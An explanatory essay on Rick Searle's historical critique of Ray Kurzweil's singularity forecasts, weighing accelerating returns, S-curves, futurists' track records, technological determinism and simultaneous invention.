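# Rick Searle's Historical Critique of the Technological Singularity

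## Who is Rick Searle, and which claims was he answering?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast and deep for people to foresee. Its best-known proponent is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and later a director of engineering at Google. Rick Searle is an American essayist who, from 2011 onward, asked whether history gives reason to believe this prediction. He came to the question from the history of science and of utopian politics, and is not an AI researcher.

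Most of Searle's work appeared first on his blog, Utopia or Dystopia. He describes its subject as the long human habit of imagining paradise or doom, and the periodic attempts to build the paradise. He wanted to use that tradition to understand present-day ideologies. When a reader asked whether utopia is something people can work for or only a dream, he answered that he had started the blog to find out and still was not sure. That interest led him to Kurzweil, and he called the coming epoch "the mother of all utopias", though Kurzweil himself calls it neither utopian nor dystopian.

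Much of the blog also ran at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank where, by Searle's account, most of the writers were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to move past the limits of the human body and mind. His criticism of transhumanists therefore often appeared alongside their own writing. He avoided the label himself but said that he sympathised with many of their positions. He had a contributor profile at IEET, which Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, linked to when he appeared on its podcast. He spent that episode on what disturbed him in and around the movement: the transhumanist novelist Zoltan Istvan, the sociologist Steve Fuller, and the "neoreactionaries" of Silicon Valley, who reject democracy.

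His widest recognition came from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which funds research on basic problems in physics and runs essay contests open to anyone. Its 2014 contest asked, "How should humanity steer the future?" Aguirre, Foster and Merali (2016) count 155 entries in their *Introduction* to the prize volume, which prints fourteen of them. Searle's essay, "The Cartography of the Future: Recovering Utopia for the 21st Century", is the seventh chapter. FQxI lists it among six third-prize winners; the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder won first prize. Searle took the honour lightly. In *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?*, a blog post about the contest, he discussed eight other people's essays at length and ended with three sentences on his own, the last of which was "Go figure." He won another third prize in a later contest, "Wandering Towards a Goal", according to FQxI's *Essay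 Competition Winners* page, and that essay was published in book form as *From Athena to AI* (2018).

He is also not John Searle, the philosopher whose "Chinese room" thought experiment is a famous argument against the idea that a running program understands anything. The two are easy to confuse because both wrote about thinking machines. In the contest's online forum, Rick Searle joked that he had both the philosopher and the cartoonist Ronald Searle to live up to, and hoped he shared some of their genes.

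### What Kurzweil predicted

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil recalls noticing as an inventor in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong. He started to model technological trends so that he could design each product for the components that would exist when it was ready. He later developed these models into a general theory, which he set out in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001).

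Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next. People also put more resources into a process as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself begins to grow. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually runs out of potential, but a different method then takes over and growth continues. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he applies the law to both the first cells and the personal computer.

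Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his line curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology to continue this trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 but computing to keep accelerating by other means.

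Kurzweil claims that the rate of progress for technology as a whole doubles more slowly, once every decade. His most quoted number follows from this: the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If each decade runs at twice the pace of the one before, the first yields 20 years' worth of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same rule gives the whole twentieth century only about 20 years' worth (10 for the last decade, 5 for the decade before it, and so on), which is why Kurzweil says the new century will bring a thousand times as much progress as the old one.

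The evidence for this broader claim is weaker. Nobody can measure "progress" in instructions per second, so Kurzweil used lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and showed that the gaps between them shrink. He anticipated the charge that he had picked events to fit his claim, so he added fifteen lists compiled by other people, which show the same trend. This answers the charge of personal bias but does less to rule out a bias the lists might share, since all the compilers looked back from the present, where recent events seem more important.

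Kurzweil based his timetable for AI on the growth of computing power. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to be powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and personal computers by 2020. Adequate software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge who converses by text cannot tell the machine from a person. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a stronger forecast from him for 2029, that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". It also quotes his forecast that by 2045, the year he gives for the singularity, people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), kept both dates.

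Kurzweil considers the merger of humans and machines as important as the machines themselves. He predicts that tiny robots in the brain's capillaries will connect neurons to computers. A person's biological intelligence will stay more or less fixed in capacity, while the artificial part will at least double every year and so come to predominate. After the singularity, there will be no distinction between human and machine. He insists that the result will still count as human, because ours is the species that reaches beyond its limits. He also expects biotechnology and then nanotechnology to reverse ageing, so that people "will be able to live as long as we want", which he distinguishes from living forever. Searle's summary puts more emphasis on uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, which is also in Kurzweil's book.

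Kurzweil uses the word "singularitarian" for someone who understands the Singularity and has thought through what it means for their own life. In his early essays, Searle calls the same people "Singularians."

### The lily pond

Kurzweil tells a story about a lake to explain why such a forecast could be right and still sound absurd. The lake's owner watches for months while a few lily pads double every few days. He leaves on holiday when they cover less than 1 percent of the water, and returns a few weeks later to find that they have covered all of it and killed his fish. Searle borrowed the image to describe Kurzweil's graphs in "Koestler, Kurzweil, Wakefulness", an essay he posted on Utopia or Dystopia with a companion piece, "Accelerando II".

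Neither man gives a full set of numbers, so suppose that the lilies double daily and fill the pond on day 30. The lilies cover half as much of the pond on each day as on the next, so on day *n* they cover 1/2^(30 − *n*) of the surface.

| Day | Doublings still to come | Share of the pond covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | about 0.1% |
| 23 | 7 | about 0.8% |
| 25 | 5 | about 3% |
| 29 | 1 | 50% |
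| 30 | 0 | 100% |

On day 20 of the month, then, the pond still looks empty. An observer who assumed that the lilies would keep spreading by the same amount as in the past day would expect them to take more than five years to fill the pond, but they take only ten more days. Kurzweil calls this mistake the "intuitive linear view" and thinks that nearly all forecasters make it, including scientists. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project. In 1990, sceptics had just seen a year's work yield one ten-thousandth of the genome, and concluded that the whole would take a century or more.

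The story shows how doubling looks to someone living through it. It gives no reason to think that any particular thing is doubling or will continue to, and the size of the pond limits the growth. Kurzweil's answer to such limits is that a new method takes over when the old one is exhausted, so much of his case depends on whether a new method always turns up.

### Accelerating returns and the intelligence explosion

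The word "singularity" also refers to an idea that is older than Kurzweil's law and different in kind. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, which could design still better ones. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named this idea the singularity in the 1980s and developed it in a 1993 paper for a NASA-organised symposium. He compared the change to the gap between humans and the lower animals, and thought it might happen almost instantly and beyond any hope of control.

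Kurzweil's law generalises from historical data about many technologies, most of them made by ordinary people. Good argued that if a machine is better than people at designing machines, runaway improvement follows. His argument doesn't depend on historical data, and it would apply just as well if technology had advanced slowly for centuries before someone built the first such machine.

The two also differ in shape. In plain exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, and the quantity is finite on any date. If instead each generation of machines is twice as capable as the last and designs its successor in half the time, the steps might take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. The total approaches four years, so in theory capability becomes infinite at a fixed date, which is what mathematicians mean by a singularity. Real machines would run into physical limits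 well before then, and in the passages Kurzweil quotes, neither Good nor Vinge commits to this schedule. Kurzweil's curve is steeper than a plain exponential because his doubling times shrink, but he says it contains no mathematical discontinuity. In his account, growth rates stay finite, and the change will look like a break in history only to people who have not upgraded themselves.

Readers can miss the difference because Kurzweil treats the second idea as part of the first. He quotes Good and Vinge with approval, and he describes machines that rewrite their own designs in ever faster cycles as exactly what his formula predicts. He also needs these machines because, as he concedes, unaided humans cannot think fast enough to keep the pace rising indefinitely. His solution is a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, for whom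 one calendar year would be like a millennium. They would first develop technology to make themselves even smarter.

An objection to one claim may therefore leave the other standing, but Kurzweil's forecast depends partly on Good's claim. If a historian showed that progress comes in bursts separated by long plateaus, that would weaken Kurzweil's law and his dates but not Good's conditional. If an engineer showed that self-improving machines would quickly hit diminishing returns, that would undermine Good's conditional and also the last and steepest part of Kurzweil's forecast. Kurzweil's record of computing up to now would still stand, since people produced that progress without such machines.

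Searle wrote about both ideas without distinguishing them. The Koestler essay discusses Kurzweil and his exponential graphs. "Accelerando II", about a Charles Stross novel, describes machines that design smarter machines at ever shorter intervals, until the outcome is as far beyond people as human civilisation is beyond a slug. In it, Searle credits the idea of the singularity to Vinge and recommends Vinge's paper above everything else he links to, because Vinge, unlike "the optimist Ray Kurzweil", faced the dangers. Searle's historical arguments apply mainly to the exponential trend. He also came to reject the intelligence explosion, for other reasons.

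### The main essays

- December 2011: a review of Kevin Kelly, co-founder of *Wired* magazine and a leading believer that technology has a direction of its own.
- 2012: "Koestler, Kurzweil, Wakefulness", on Arthur Koestler's history of astronomy, *The Sleepwalkers*, and "Accelerando II", on Stross's novel.
- 2014: "The Cartography of the Future", the contest essay. It became a chapter of *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?*, edited by Aguirre, Foster and Merali (2015), which carries a 2016 copyright date.
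- November 2014: "Is AI a Myth?", on artificial intelligence itself.

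## Do earlier technological eras support a forecast of exponential progress?

Searle's first objection to Kurzweil came from Arthur Koestler's *The Sleepwalkers* (1959), a history of cosmology from Pythagoras to Newton. Searle took from the book the idea that knowledge moves in zigzags. In *Koestler, Kurzweil, Wakefulness*, he wrote that periods of progress are the exception, that little happens during long plateaus, and that humanity sometimes moves backward. He cited Koestler's example that the world knew less mathematics in 1500 than in the time of Archimedes, some seventeen centuries earlier.

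That claim is too strong for the world as a whole, since by 1500 mathematicians in India and the Islamic world had gone well past the Greeks in algebra and trigonometry. It fits western Europe better, at least for much of the Middle Ages. Machine calculation, Kurzweil's own field, has a similar gap. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) mentions ancient devices such as the Antikythera mechanism, which may have calculated astronomical dates in the first century BC. The next surviving calculating machine is Pascal's, from 1642, and Nordhaus thinks people built fewer than 100 working ones before 1800.

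Searle agreed that human knowledge advances when seen from far enough away, but he argued that a plateau can outlast a lifetime, or several centuries. Kurzweil can accept part of this, because he holds that a thousand years ago the exponential was still too flat for anyone to notice. But even a flat exponential rises, whereas in Koestler's example knowledge was lost. The example is evidence against a law that is supposed to cover all technology since the first stone tools, but weaker evidence against a forecast about the present, because printing and digital copies have made knowledge much harder to lose.

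### Missing jetpacks

Searle thought some of the best critics of the singularity belonged to what he called the "where is my jetpack?!" school. He wrote that the mid-twentieth century promised bases on Mars and cold fusion, but that we got the iPhone instead. (The famous cold fusion claim actually came later, in 1989.) Some of these critics also blame slow technological progress for present economic troubles. This is the stagnation thesis, which The Roots of Progress' *Technological stagnation* attributes to the investor Peter Thiel and the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon, with the slowdown starting around 1970. According to Cowen and a co-author, Gordon believes that no later inventions will match the benefits of those of industrialisation. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) replies that the future has arrived, but in a different form from the one science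 fiction led people to expect.

Searle added that there was "mounting evidence" of a plateau in scientific discovery, but cited none. Physics World's *Progress could be slowing down in science and technology, finds study* later reported some evidence, from an analysis that scores a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. Scores run from −1 to +1, and the average in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about 0. The measure is shaky because it falls when authors cite more older work, even if discoveries are as good as ever.

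Research effort gives firmer evidence. Thorstad and Harris (2024), summarising the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, cite an estimate that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, held only because companies spent vastly more on that research. *Science is getting harder* makes the more general point that it is unclear whether technology has slowed down, but keeping up the pace takes more and more work. This falls short of a plateau, and Kurzweil's law allows for it, since growing investment is one of the two feedback loops he describes. But investment in any one field cannot outgrow the whole economy forever, so that loop has a limit.

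### How good are technology forecasts?

The missing jetpacks are only anecdotes, but Dan Luu has checked futurists' predictions more systematically. To avoid picking his own targets, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those of their predictions that were specific and old enough to judge. Kurzweil scored 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Kurzweil's admirers usually quote 86 percent for him, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or off by only a year or two. Luu graded a list of predictions linked from an article that quoted this figure. His scores are one man's judgement, and the wide gap suggests that the results depend heavily on how generously the grader reads each prediction.

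Luu thinks Kurzweil failed mainly because he expected exponential growth nearly everywhere and rounded up the data to fit. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would rise by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu puts the actual rate then at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. For comparison, he graded some people he remembered as good forecasters, a sample he admits is biased. The programmer Steve Yegge, who knew his industry in depth, scored 50 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

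In another forecast from 2001, Kurzweil disputed a Nobel laureate's claim that self-replicating nanoscale machines were a century away. He agreed that they needed a century of progress at the current rate, but said this would take only 25 calendar years because the rate was doubling every decade. The forecast fell due in 2026, and there is no sign of such machines.

These failures are stronger evidence against the predicted dates than against the predicted direction of progress. *Futurism's Track Record*, which offers impressions from wide reading rather than a survey, concludes that past futurists were fairly good at judging what would become feasible but often expected it too soon, and were poor at predicting social effects and which products would sell. It also concludes that informed opinion nearly always underestimated what technology would be able to do. If this is right, sceptics have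 also forecast badly.

### How wide should the window be?

In his 2014 contest essay, Searle accepted that technology had done humanity enormous good but objected that the optimists were judging from too short a period. Technological civilisation is only a little over two centuries old. Even if one counts from the first farmers, it covers just 5–10 percent of our species' history, he wrote, citing the psychologist Joshua Greene.

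The upper figure is too high. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and the oldest fossils that researchers commonly assign to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, so farming covers about 4 percent of the species' history. The share is 6 percent if the species is 200,000 years old, the usual estimate when Searle wrote, and would reach 10 percent only if it were 120,000 years old. The industrial period, at roughly 250 years, is less than a tenth of 1 percent of 300,000 years. The correction helps Searle's argument. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the related complaint that Kurzweil's curves cover brief periods and have hit snags even within those.

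The longer record partly supports Kurzweil, however, because growth has itself sped up over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, points out that the human population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, later by 0.01, then by 0.1, and then by 1 percent. Thorstad, in a similar exchange, prefers to describe history as a series of moves from slower to faster growth, with each rate fairly steady while it lasted. But population growth has since slowed from a peak of about 2 percent a year in the 1960s to below 1 percent, which shows that such an acceleration can end.

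Searle's other argument was that ours is the only technological civilisation we know of. Following the science writer Lee Billings, he suggested that the lack of any sign of others might mean we are close to a technological peak, and that exponential growth since the industrial revolution is a short-lived aberration. In a comment under his 2012 essay, he had offered a darker version from Charles Stross's fiction, in which civilisations collapse as they approach the singularity.

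The argument is that if technological civilisations arise often and usually keep growing for a very long time, astronomers should have seen signs of one by now. They have not, so at least one of the two assumptions is false. Searle's suggestion depends on the second being false. But if life or intelligence is very rare, or if distant civilisations are merely hard to detect, the lack of signs is not evidence about how long growth lasts.

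Industrial growth is a single case and is still under way, so it is no better a basis for predicting when growth will stop than for predicting that it will continue. Searle mostly respected this limit in 2014, when he wrote that growth "might be" short-lived and gave reasons for uncertainty, but his 2012 remark about a plateau went further than one case allows.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Even good data from the early part of a trend cannot settle whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve. Suppose something starts at 1 and at first doubles with every step. After *n* steps, it reaches 2^*n* if growth is exponential, or *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)/2^*n*) if it follows a standard S-curve with a ceiling of *K*.

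| Step | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

At step 5 the exponential and the lower S-curve differ by 3 percent, which is less than the likely error in most historical measures of technology. By step 10 the exponential is twice as high. Raising the S-curve's ceiling a thousandfold only delays this split by ten steps, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by roughly a thousand. Someone with data only up to step 5 can't tell which curve the data follow, whether they are forecasting a slowdown or, like Kurzweil, continued exponential growth.

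The physicist Theodore Modis made a slowdown forecast of this kind. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he combined milestones from twelve sources with his own list, fitted an S-curve and put its peak around 1990. The spread of the web, gene editing and modern AI since then makes that hard to defend, though it depends on what counts as a milestone. Kurzweil has charted the same milestones as evidence of acceleration. Kevin Kelly points out on his blog, The Technium, that such charts measure time backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale, so the trend will seem to shoot to infinity "just about now" in whatever year someone draws it.

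Kurzweil replies that when one technology's S-curve ends, a new technology begins another. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers shrank until they could no longer hold a vacuum and transistors replaced them. He adds that 110 years of computing data show no effect from the Great Depression, the world wars or the Cold War. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an investor's update of his chart, repeats the claim about wars and recessions.

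Nordhaus's price and performance data for 253 devices, from hand calculation to modern computers, allow a test. He used them to measure the cost of standard computations. Before the 1940s he found gains of around 3 percent a year, about as fast as the rest of the economy. That is a doubling roughly every 23 years, whereas Kurzweil has one every three years for 1910 to 1950. Nordhaus's statistical test shows a sharp break at about 1944. From 1945 to 1980 costs fell at 37 percent a year, which halves them in under two years, and after 1980 at 64 percent, which halves them in thirteen months. The decline was slower in the 1970s, at 22 percent a year. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, estimates much larger pre-war gains than Nordhaus does, but he also finds that the pace quickened with the electronic computers of the war.

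Kurzweil is right that wars did not hold computing back. But the Second World War seems to have affected the record more than any other event, because governments paid for electronic machines they urgently needed. This is good evidence for Searle's view that progress depends on events. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tests six long datasets, rejects a plain exponential for all of them, and finds that growth with shrinking doubling times fits. That matches Kurzweil's upward-bending line, but a single jump in the 1940s would also bend the line upward.

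In computing, a new method has so far replaced the old one each time. In aviation, jets replaced propellers, but supersonic airliners entered service and were later withdrawn, and the speed record that an American spy plane set in 1976 stood for decades. Kurzweil's reply describes what happened in computing but doesn't explain why the next method must arrive on time in another industry.

### What falling AI costs can show

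AI, at least, has not plateaued since Searle's essay. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than eighteen months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

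Much of the gain has come from better methods rather than faster chips. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Kurzweil based his timetable on hardware, so the trend supports his expectation of rapid progress more than his account of how it would happen. The data also cover only a few years, and the table above applies to them too.

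None of this measures progress in general. If developing a drug takes ten years, including one year of computation, instant computing would still leave nine years of work. Thorstad and Harris report that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, weather prediction and protein folding, among other problems. Gwern's *Scientific stagnation* describes the general worry that the remaining problems get harder as fast as computers get better.

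Jaime Sevilla, an AI forecaster, gives the best answer to this in the discussion under Thorstad and Harris's summary. He argues that standard economic models predict accelerating growth despite diminishing returns if AI can replace people at most useful work, because the economy can then spend its output on more AI workers. In the drug example, this means AI would also have to speed up the other nine years. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, only a reason to demand strong evidence.

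Economic statistics do not yet show a general acceleration. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, Kurzweil claims that exponential technology produces exponential economic growth. But Ed Felten explains in the Princeton CITP post that any steady percentage growth is exponential, so an economy that grows by 3 percent every year is already growing exponentially. Acceleration would mean a rising growth rate. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* reports that growth in productivity and GDP per head has slowed, though it notes that some disagree.

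### Rapid change and cruelty

Searle drew a second lesson from Koestler, who was influenced by the Second World War and feared what a morally immature species would do with technical power. In 2012 Searle wrote that rapid technological change seems to coincide with the periods when people treat each other worst. His examples were Iron Age warfare, the religious wars that followed the printing press, and the industrial revolution and total war. He said that technical knowledge does not bring moral development, "quite the opposite".

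Two years later he wrote that life has been "incomparably better" since the industrial revolution on any social measure, including violence and war as well as longevity, child mortality, height and income. He cited Kelly and two other well-known optimists, Matt Ridley and Peter Diamandis, so he conceded the point using his opponents' evidence.

The two statements can both be true if the first is about transitions and the second about where they lead. A society might pass through decades of slaughter while it absorbs a new technology and still end up safer than before. Even that weaker claim needs more support than Searle gave it, because three examples cannot establish a pattern without considering the cases that don't fit. The Mongol conquests were hugely destructive without any comparable burst of invention, and the decades after 1945 combined very fast technological change with no direct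 war between the great powers. The gap of more than a century and a half between Gutenberg's press and the start of the Thirty Years' War is also long for a transition.

The stronger claim, that technical progress works against moral progress, is inconsistent with Searle's concession about violence, and he seems to have dropped it. In 2012 he saw no moral progress comparable to technical progress, but in 2014 he credited utopian thinkers, including those who opposed slavery, with continually widening humanity's moral horizon. When he discussed danger in the later essay, he relied on humanity's luck in surviving the Cold War. He kept Koestler's idea that people might have avoided some of the carnage if they had first considered what they were doing, which assumes that they had a choice.

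## Is the course of technology already decided?

In "The Cartography of the Future", his chapter in the Springer volume edited by Aguirre and colleagues, Searle mainly asked whether people can choose the course of technology. He criticized technological determinism, the view that technology follows a set course and carries society with it, whatever people choose. The question matters for AI because, as Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable*, prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about the machines.

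### How utopia became a forecast

Searle begins with utopias that had little to do with machines. Plato's *Republic* gave women an equal place in the city. Thomas More's *Utopia* openly attacked early capitalism. Francis Bacon put science at the centre of his *New Atlantis*, but as a work of charity that would relieve human suffering. Nineteenth-century reformers built small communities to try out a more humane capitalism, the abolition of slavery and equality between the sexes. Searle reads all of them as starting from human values and asking what kind of society would fit those values.

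Searle places the turning point at Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward: 2000–1887* (1888), whose hero falls asleep in Boston and wakes more than a century later. Bellamy's ideal society depended on technical progress and was set in the future instead of on a distant island. By then the industrial revolution had led people to expect a future unlike the past, and Darwin's theory seemed to give scientific backing to the idea that later stages of history are more advanced.

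Searle thinks physics then encouraged people to believe that this future was fixed. The French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate everything that would happen. People looked for laws of history that would work in the same way. In Searle's account, they gave up control over the future almost as soon as they discovered that it could be different.

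Searle argues that the Nazis and Stalinists believed they knew history's destination and used violence to make people fit it. He agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that these utopias were dangerous because they treated human beings like billiard balls. But Searle says Popper, who traced totalitarian thinking back to Plato, was wrong to find its seeds in the whole utopian tradition. Totalitarians claimed that history had to end in their society, and Searle sees no such claim in the older utopias.

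This correction is fair to More, but Popper also had an objection that doesn't depend on determinism. Anyone who redesigns a whole society at once needs enormous power, has to silence objectors, and changes so much that nobody can tell which change caused which result. More's imaginary island, for example, enslaves citizens who twice travel without permission. Searle in effect accepts this objection, since he adopts Popper's alternative, "piecemeal social engineering", or reform in small steps. The link to physics is the weakest part of Searle's history. Marxists did claim to know the laws of history, but Nazi ideology drew far more on theories of race than on Newton's physics.

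Searle also conflates two ideas that are both called "determinism". Laplace's intellect would have to include people's decisions in its calculation, because decisions have effects even if they also have causes. A technological determinist claims instead that much the same machines will arrive whatever people decide. Disproving the first idea would not disprove the second. A reader in the contest's online forum pointed out that physics had moved on from determinism a century earlier. Searle agreed, but replied that the people who still held a version of it owned and ran some of the world's richest companies.

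### Luck in the Cold War

Searle's own argument for an open future draws on the Cold War. He writes that humanity came very close to destroying itself more than once during that period. He names no incidents, but in a well-known one from September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm.

Optimists who see steady progress leave out this luck. Searle thinks pessimists make the same mistake in reverse. In Walter Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959), monks preserve scientific knowledge after a nuclear war, and civilisation slowly recovers and then destroys itself again. Searle calls the book brilliant but as deterministic as anything a technophile has written. Humanity was fated neither to survive the Cold War nor to perish in it.

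The near misses are good evidence that the use of a technology can depend on one person's judgement, but much weaker evidence about whether somebody would have invented it anyway.

Searle concedes much to the determinists about the past. He writes that industrialisation may have been "effectively irresistible" once it gained momentum, because it lifted enormous numbers of people out of a struggle for basic needs. In his view, pressing on was the best option even when the results looked frightening. He thinks people have more choice now because developed societies no longer need the next machine to escape hunger. New technology also reaches further into memory, privacy, work and relationships, where people can reasonably ask whether they want it. This reasoning is persuasive for a rich country deciding about brain implants, but less so for people in a poor country or patients with an incurable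 disease, who may still feel they have no alternative.

### Why hurry?

According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil treats his law of accelerating returns as proof that the singularity is inevitable rather than merely likely. In the Koestler essay on Utopia or Dystopia, Searle found this hard to reconcile with how believers behave. They say the singularity is the destiny of the universe once intelligent life emerges, yet individual inventors pursue it relentlessly. Searle asked why anyone would push so hard towards something they were bound to reach, especially if haste endangered humanity.

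A determinist has two good answers. One, from the ancient Stoics, is that a patient who is fated to recover may be fated to recover through the doctor's visit. Likewise, the singularity could be inevitable because people like Kurzweil will always work towards it. The other answer is that the singularity is inevitable but its date is not. Kurzweil was 64 when Searle wrote and would be 97 in 2045, so a delay of twenty years could matter more to him than anything else about the future.

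Searle saw the second answer himself. He concluded that singularitarians hurry because they are terrified of death and are willing to risk humanity to avoid their own. That is an unkind guess about motives, but it shows that the behaviour he found puzzling is consistent. A moral objection remains. Anyone who can bring the date forward can presumably also delay it, so inevitability is no excuse for refusing to spend a decade on safety. The Stoic answer also has a drawback, because it relies on a prediction that enough people will keep trying, and politics might change whether they do.

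One commenter under the essay, a science-fiction writer named Matt, judged from 100,000 years of human history that the singularity was "somewhat inevitable" in this century or the next, and said he was scared that it might come soon. Searle replied that he was less certain. Koestler had lived through communism, which also claimed to know where history was going, and had come to doubt that science had any inevitable course. Searle added that calling the outcome determined ignores how actively people such as Kurzweil and Google's Sergey Brin were pursuing it, and discourages attempts to shape it around humanistic values. The discouraging effect of a belief doesn't show that it is false, so Searle also needed to answer the evidence for inevitability.

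### Simultaneous invention and the Amish

The best evidence comes from Kevin Kelly. In *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), he argues that once the supporting technologies exist, if one inventor doesn't take the next step, another will. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876. At least 23 people invented incandescent bulbs before Edison. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 62 percent said that someone else had anticipated their work at least once.

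Kelly's strongest example is from the Second World War, when secrecy made copying difficult. Six teams in four countries each worked out the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb. Kelly accepts the implication that the abstract invention is inevitable but its particular form is not, and that the particulars often matter more to us.

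As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, examples like these prove that simultaneous discovery is possible but not that it is common. Kelly partly answers this with the work of the psychologist Dean Simonton, who sorted 1,546 multiple discoveries by their number of independent finders. The numbers followed a Poisson distribution, which is what chance would produce. If each discovery has λ finders on average, the share with exactly *k* finders is e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!. If λ is 1, 37 percent of discoveries have one finder, 18 percent have two, 8 percent have three or more, and the remaining 37 percent have none, though someone may make those discoveries later. This pattern makes individual inventors look replaceable, but it also suggests that many ideas go undiscovered for some time after they become possible.

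In his 2011 review of Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* for American Scientist, the historian David Nye asks why, if the sequence of inventions is inevitable, the Maya, Aztecs and Incas did not develop the wheel, and why Japan adopted the gun and then gave it up for centuries. Kelly uses the missing wheel, which people in the Americas had only on toys, as evidence that the continents developed separately. He could reply that a cart is little use without oxen or horses, so conditions were not right. But "conditions" must then also include money and institutions, which people control. By Kelly's account, physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor within months of Bell Labs. France chose to invest in nuclear power instead of its telephone system, and Westinghouse closed the laboratory.

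Searle criticized Kelly's view of what people can do about technology, without disputing the record of simultaneous invention. He said Kelly allows only for individuals to accept or refuse a gadget. Yet Kelly's favourite example of people who control technology is the Amish, and they do it as a community. Kelly's own essay *Amish Hackers*, on The Technium, describes them as ingenious tinkerers who are selective about technology rather than hostile to it. According to Newport's summary, *approach technology like the amish*, they start with what they value most and then ask whether a given device does more harm than good. Searle thought the older utopians worked the same way.

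The Amish example helps Searle less than he supposed. Newport explains that an Amish enthusiast who wants to try something new asks the parish bishops for permission, so control is communal but not very democratic. Kelly had also considered whether everyone could live this way. According to Reagle's review of *What Technology Wants*, he thinks humanity as a whole cannot wait 50 to 100 years to see how a technology turns out for others, because there would be no others to watch. He prefers to try new ideas at once, assess them continually and correct harm quickly. This approach suits a telephone better than a change that nobody can undo. Searle told another commenter that he worried less about gadgets than about technologies that alter people themselves, such as the genetic engineering of children and implants linking brains to AI.

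### Steel, utopia and a single god

Elsewhere Searle compared belief in a fixed technological future with older ideologies. In "Accelerando II", on Utopia or Dystopia, he discussed the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they use. A Type II civilisation uses all the energy from its star, and a Type III civilisation uses all the energy from its galaxy. The scale projects an existing trend far into the future. If humanity's energy use grew by 1 percent a year, it would match the sun's output in about 3,000 years.

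Searle thought Marxist assumptions lay behind this, along with a "cult of bigness". Soviet planners had produced more and more steel without asking what it was for. Throwing resources at a problem may have saved the country in the war, he wrote, but it later produced an economy too complex to direct, with living standards well below the West's. Kardashev's nationality is not evidence about whether civilisations tend to expand. Searle's point about steel is a better argument, because it applies to any measure of growth that people mistake for a purpose, including computations per dollar.

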